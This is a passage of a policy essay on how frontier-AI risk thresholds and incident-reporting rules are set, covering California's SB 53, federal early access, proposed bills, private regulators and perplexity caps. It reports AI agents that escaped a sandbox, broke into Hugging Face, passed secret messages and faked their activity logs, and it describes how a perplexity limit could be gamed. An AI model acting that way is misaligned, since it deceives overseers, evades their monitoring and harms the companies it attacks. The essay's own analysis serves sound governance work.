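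Technical progress is a bigger problem than evasion. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by around 400% a year. If this means that developers need only a quarter as much compute each year to reach the same ability, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> calculations today would take 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year and about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> the year after, which is below even the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, as computing power gets cheaper, smaller companies will cross the thresholds with models that are no longer at the frontier.

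Ball points out that many thresholds written before "reasoning" models appeared would not have covered them, although they were plainly among the most advanced models. Reasoning models learn to work through problems step by step, mostly in a later stage of training that rewards correct answers. SB 53 partly fixes the problem by counting the compute used in later training. It doesn't count the compute used to run a finished model, even though many models can solve harder problems when they use more of it.

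### A hack below California's reporting threshold

SB 53 lets developers write their own capability thresholds, but the legislature decided which "critical safety incidents" they must report to the state. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the state concluded that the law didn't require a report.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons. It says that the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

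The text of the law, which AGORA reproduces, is less clear-cut. Three of its four categories require harm. The fourth requires no injury and covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The exclusion for tests applies only to the fourth category, and only to tests "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI.

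The agents may well have met the first part of that definition. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

The remaining condition is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents were trying to steal the answers to a test, which is far less serious than the 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in the law's definition. But models that escape, cover their tracks and attack another company together are also an example of what the legislators were worried about. A court could reasonably decide either way.

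Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR and Redwood published their findings later that month. The office has since told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the fourth category didn't apply.

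An imposed threshold can therefore be as open to interpretation as OpenAI's "ambiguous" rule about safeguards. The developer makes the first judgment, since the state may never hear about an incident the developer considers too minor. But under an imposed threshold, unlike OpenAI's rule, an official or a court can overrule the developer. In this case, the official agreed that no report was due.

### What legislators removed

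California's legislators foresaw an incident very like the Hugging Face attack but dropped that kind of incident from their bill. The July 2025 draft, which the California State Assembly summarized for a hearing, defined reportable incidents more broadly than the law that passed in September.

| Kind of incident | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) | Reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
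| A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm | Reportable | Reportable |
| A developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or damage to money or property | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test for this behavior | Reportable | Reportable if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

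The attack would probably have counted under the draft, because investigating and repairing a break-in costs money. The draft also had no catastrophic-risk test in the last row. Some amendments made the law stricter, such as one that lowered the number of deaths that defines a catastrophe from 100 to 50. But the California State Assembly lists the narrower incident categories among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The same list includes dropping independent audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and exempting reasonable statements made in good faith.

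*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI had lobbied against the bill. There is no sign that it asked for this particular change. Still, under premise 5, a party that gains from laxity will choose it, and companies that don't write the threshold themselves can pursue laxity through lobbying. Premise 7 is also weaker than it looks. A developer can't rewrite an imposed threshold alone, but legislators can loosen one under pressure, and a new president can revoke one on his first day in office.

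California will also find it hard to update this definition. The Department of Technology's yearly review covers the definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer, but not the definition of an incident. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If developers and officials keep reading the law as they did last summer, the first summary could contain no incidents, even though AI agents broke into several companies during the year it covers.

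### What companies disclosed without a duty

OpenAI told the public about the attack anyway, after Hugging Face reported a breach. Public pressure and the risk that someone else would identify the culprit may explain the disclosure. They explain less well why OpenAI had announced a day earlier that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents that SB 53 didn't cover. In 2026, the public therefore learned more about this kind of incident from voluntary disclosures than from those the law required.

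Those disclosures had gaps. Reuters later linked OpenAI to an incident the company had not disclosed, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website in May. KQED points out that other developers' silence doesn't mean they had no incidents.

A company that discloses voluntarily also decides how much outsiders can investigate. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. OpenAI deserves credit for letting them in, but the agreement excluded the questions most likely to embarrass its managers.

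In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this could create a "moat" by raising costs for smaller competitors, though he added that the protections might also be necessary. Both possible motives, limiting competition and improving safety, fit the exception to the ratchet effect discussed earlier, because OpenAI was already paying for this kind of monitoring.

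Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California needs to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and to decide how officials should sort through it. The state could require a confidential report whenever a model gains access to an outside system without permission, regardless of the damage. This rule would produce many trivial reports, but each would have such minor consequences for the developer that it would have little reason to hide an incident.

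### Early access for the federal government

A government that tests a model itself depends less on what the developer declares. In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. It reports that on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

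The public knows almost nothing about what this access has uncovered. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether government testers have found a danger that a developer missed or concealed, or what test result would lead to a restriction.

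Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed finding could help an attacker, and a developer can't aim just below a line it doesn't know. But a developer unsure of the consequences may prepare for the worst. Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales of its best models. A company that fears a similar loss could take part in a voluntary program as late as possible, or share as little as it can. There is no public evidence that any company has done so, but such evidence probably wouldn't appear while the results stay secret.

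### California's plan for state standards

In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. These include a "kill switch", according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The resulting recommendations, released on November 18, propose that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

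The recommendations would require companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and release, and to report more kinds of incident. The state could cap the use of AI to design its own successors and, in an emergency, order an immediate shutdown. The legislature would still have to write these recommendations into law, which would give the industry another chance to narrow them.

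Newsom has already signed two laws that provide some of the machinery. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. SB 813 creates a framework for organizations that verify AI systems. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) analyzed SB 813 in July, before it became law. At that stage, the bill called for a commission that would write two standards:

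- a minimum standard, for checking whether an AI system complies with state law;
- an advanced standard, for checking whether it goes well beyond the law and keeps risk at an appropriate level.

Like the Illinois audit, the minimum standard would do little about lax thresholds. An auditor applying the advanced standard could ask whether a developer's threshold was too high. But the July bill didn't require developers to undergo either audit, and it created no liability simply for failing to meet a standard. A company with a lax threshold could therefore decline the advanced audit. The November recommendations would close this gap if the state wrote a baseline for thresholds and made the checks compulsory.

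Anthropic now supports compulsory checks. The committee quotes a June 2026 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing that any model above a compute threshold should undergo testing by a qualified third party. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government could block or reverse a release. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would give evaluators the unredacted risk report and the company's most capable models, and let them publish their criticisms. Compute works well for selecting which models to test, and this approach leaves the harder judgment about risk to people who can examine the model.

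### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress had made three major proposals by December 4, 2026, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Three US legislative proposals differ in how much they rely on developers' own reports. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

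A requirement for approval changes what a developer has reason to misreport. Under a self-set threshold, the developer can avoid a delay by saying its model isn't dangerous enough to reach the threshold. If every advanced model needs approval, the developer faces a delay anyway, and its best way to shorten the delay is to exaggerate its safeguards. The regulator would then need to test the safeguards at least as carefully as the model's abilities.

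Resident evaluators address the problem more directly, because they could watch the tests and see the drafts that managers sent back. They raise *p* in the earlier inequality, the chance that someone discovers a concealed crossing. But they might become friendly with the people they are supposed to watch, so a government would probably want to rotate them.

### Licensed private regulators

Gallagher cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for the government to leave the technical rules to licensed private regulators. In their *Regulatory Markets* (2023), each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the government would revoke the license of any regulator whose companies fall short. Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor, advised on California's November recommendations, and Clark co-founded Anthropic.

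Private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better tests, so the rules could change faster than a statute. The weak point is that outcomes are hard to measure. As the earlier example of a 1-in-1,000 yearly catastrophe shows, a century could pass without any sign that a regulator was failing. The government would have to judge regulators on things it can observe sooner, such as how often outside testers defeat the safeguards of the companies each regulator oversees.

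Companies would also choose and pay their own regulator, as the plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. A regulator known for strictness could lose customers. The government could assign companies to regulators at random, but that would remove most of the competition.

Ball proposes a voluntary version, in which developers that opt in to oversight by a private body would receive protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. His plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom among these bodies. A developer caught lying by its private regulator could lose the legal protection, which works like a larger fine, but the developers with the most to hide could choose not to join.

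### Limiting how well a model predicts

OpenAI's call for agreed limits on superintelligence needs something to measure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next)

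Suppose a model gave the next four words in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit on capability would presumably prohibit models with a perplexity below an agreed level.

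Like compute, perplexity is a single number that a regulator could check if every developer used the same unseen text and counted words the same way. It also reflects what a model has learned, not just how much compute the developer used. But OpenAI wants to limit how capable AI becomes "relative to people", and language models already predict text better than people do, so human performance gives no obvious place to set the limit.

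Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Such training can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

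Gaming this measure could be easy. Suppose a developer adjusts the model above to halve each of those four probabilities and spread the rest evenly over its whole vocabulary. Its perplexity roughly doubles, from 4 to 8, but it still ranks the possible next words in the same order. If it always picks the most likely word, its output stays the same. An inspector with access to the model's internals could find a trick this crude, but a developer could hide a weakness more subtly during training.

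Kaplan also published Anthropic's own figures on the measure and offered to collaborate. Those figures have no consequences for Anthropic yet, and the company may be less forthcoming once they could stop it from training a model.

### Expertise, obsolescence and capture

The experts surveyed by Schuett, Choi and colleagues generally wanted neither companies nor governments to set thresholds alone. Raman and her co-authors likewise recommend that developers, officials and outside experts deliberate together, and that thresholds include a margin of safety. These are informed opinions about who should have a say, but the survey did not test which arrangement makes developers more honest.

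Governments have also struggled to set thresholds. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU announced that they would define thresholds for severe AI risks before a summit in France the following February. That summit ended without common thresholds. Raman and colleagues urged governments to accept "good, not perfect" ones, but even a rough threshold requires officials who understand the tests.

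Those people are scarce, and they move between employers. Like Ball, other contributors to the Carnegie report on SB 53 have since changed jobs. One of its writers has joined Anthropic, and another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services. None of this suggests misconduct, and the state needs such recruits, but it means that the people writing an imposed threshold may have worked for the companies it binds, or may hope to.

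Ball proposes regulating companies instead of models to keep rules from going out of date. Developers now update their models almost weekly, so a rule that applies to "a model" may soon be hard to apply, whereas a company stays identifiable. A company-wide rule would also cover models that developers never release, like one of those that attacked Hugging Face. It would establish who has to report, but someone would still have to decide which abilities require action, and that decision would go out of date too.

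Capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, is a serious objection to imposed thresholds, as SB 53's amendments suggest. It is a weaker argument for self-set thresholds, which give the company control from the start. In the July version of SB 813, companies that develop or use AI would hold two of the commission's seven seats. The other five members would be an academic, representatives of civil society and workers, the attorney general, and the head of the state accountancy board. They could outvote the companies, but only the academic would need experience in AI safety research, so the commission might still depend on the companies to interpret test results.
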